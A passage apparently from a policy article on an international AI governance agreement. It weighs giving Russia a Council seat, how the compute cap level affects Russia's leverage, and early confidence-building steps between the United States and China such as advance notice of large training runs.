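Russia would also want a seat on the Council, which decides by consensus. It could then block inspections, new limits and the budget, much as it has blocked progress in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. But a full seat would also give Russia the status it wants and a reason to defend the agreement, and would make it a less likely refuge for banned projects. Leaving Russia out would mean relying on threats, and a threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is not very credible.

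How much Russia matters at the start depends on the cap. Russia's smuggled servers would need more than a year to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the United States and China could begin without Russia. But under the draft's cap of 10²⁴, Russia could undermine the agreement in its first week. The United States and China would therefore do better to start with a high cap and bring Russia in before lowering it. Until then, the draft would let them invite Russia to Council meetings without a vote, though Russia would probably consider this a junior role.

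Scher and colleagues expect governments to reach the full agreement in stages. The early stages include a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on essential services such as power grids, secure channels between officials, and advance notice of large training runs. The incident channel that China and the United States agreed on in September is a start on the secure channels. Beijing would find a no-first-use promise easy to make, since it already has one for nuclear weapons. Advance notice of training runs would be a better test of both governments, because each would have to tell its main rival something it now keeps secret.
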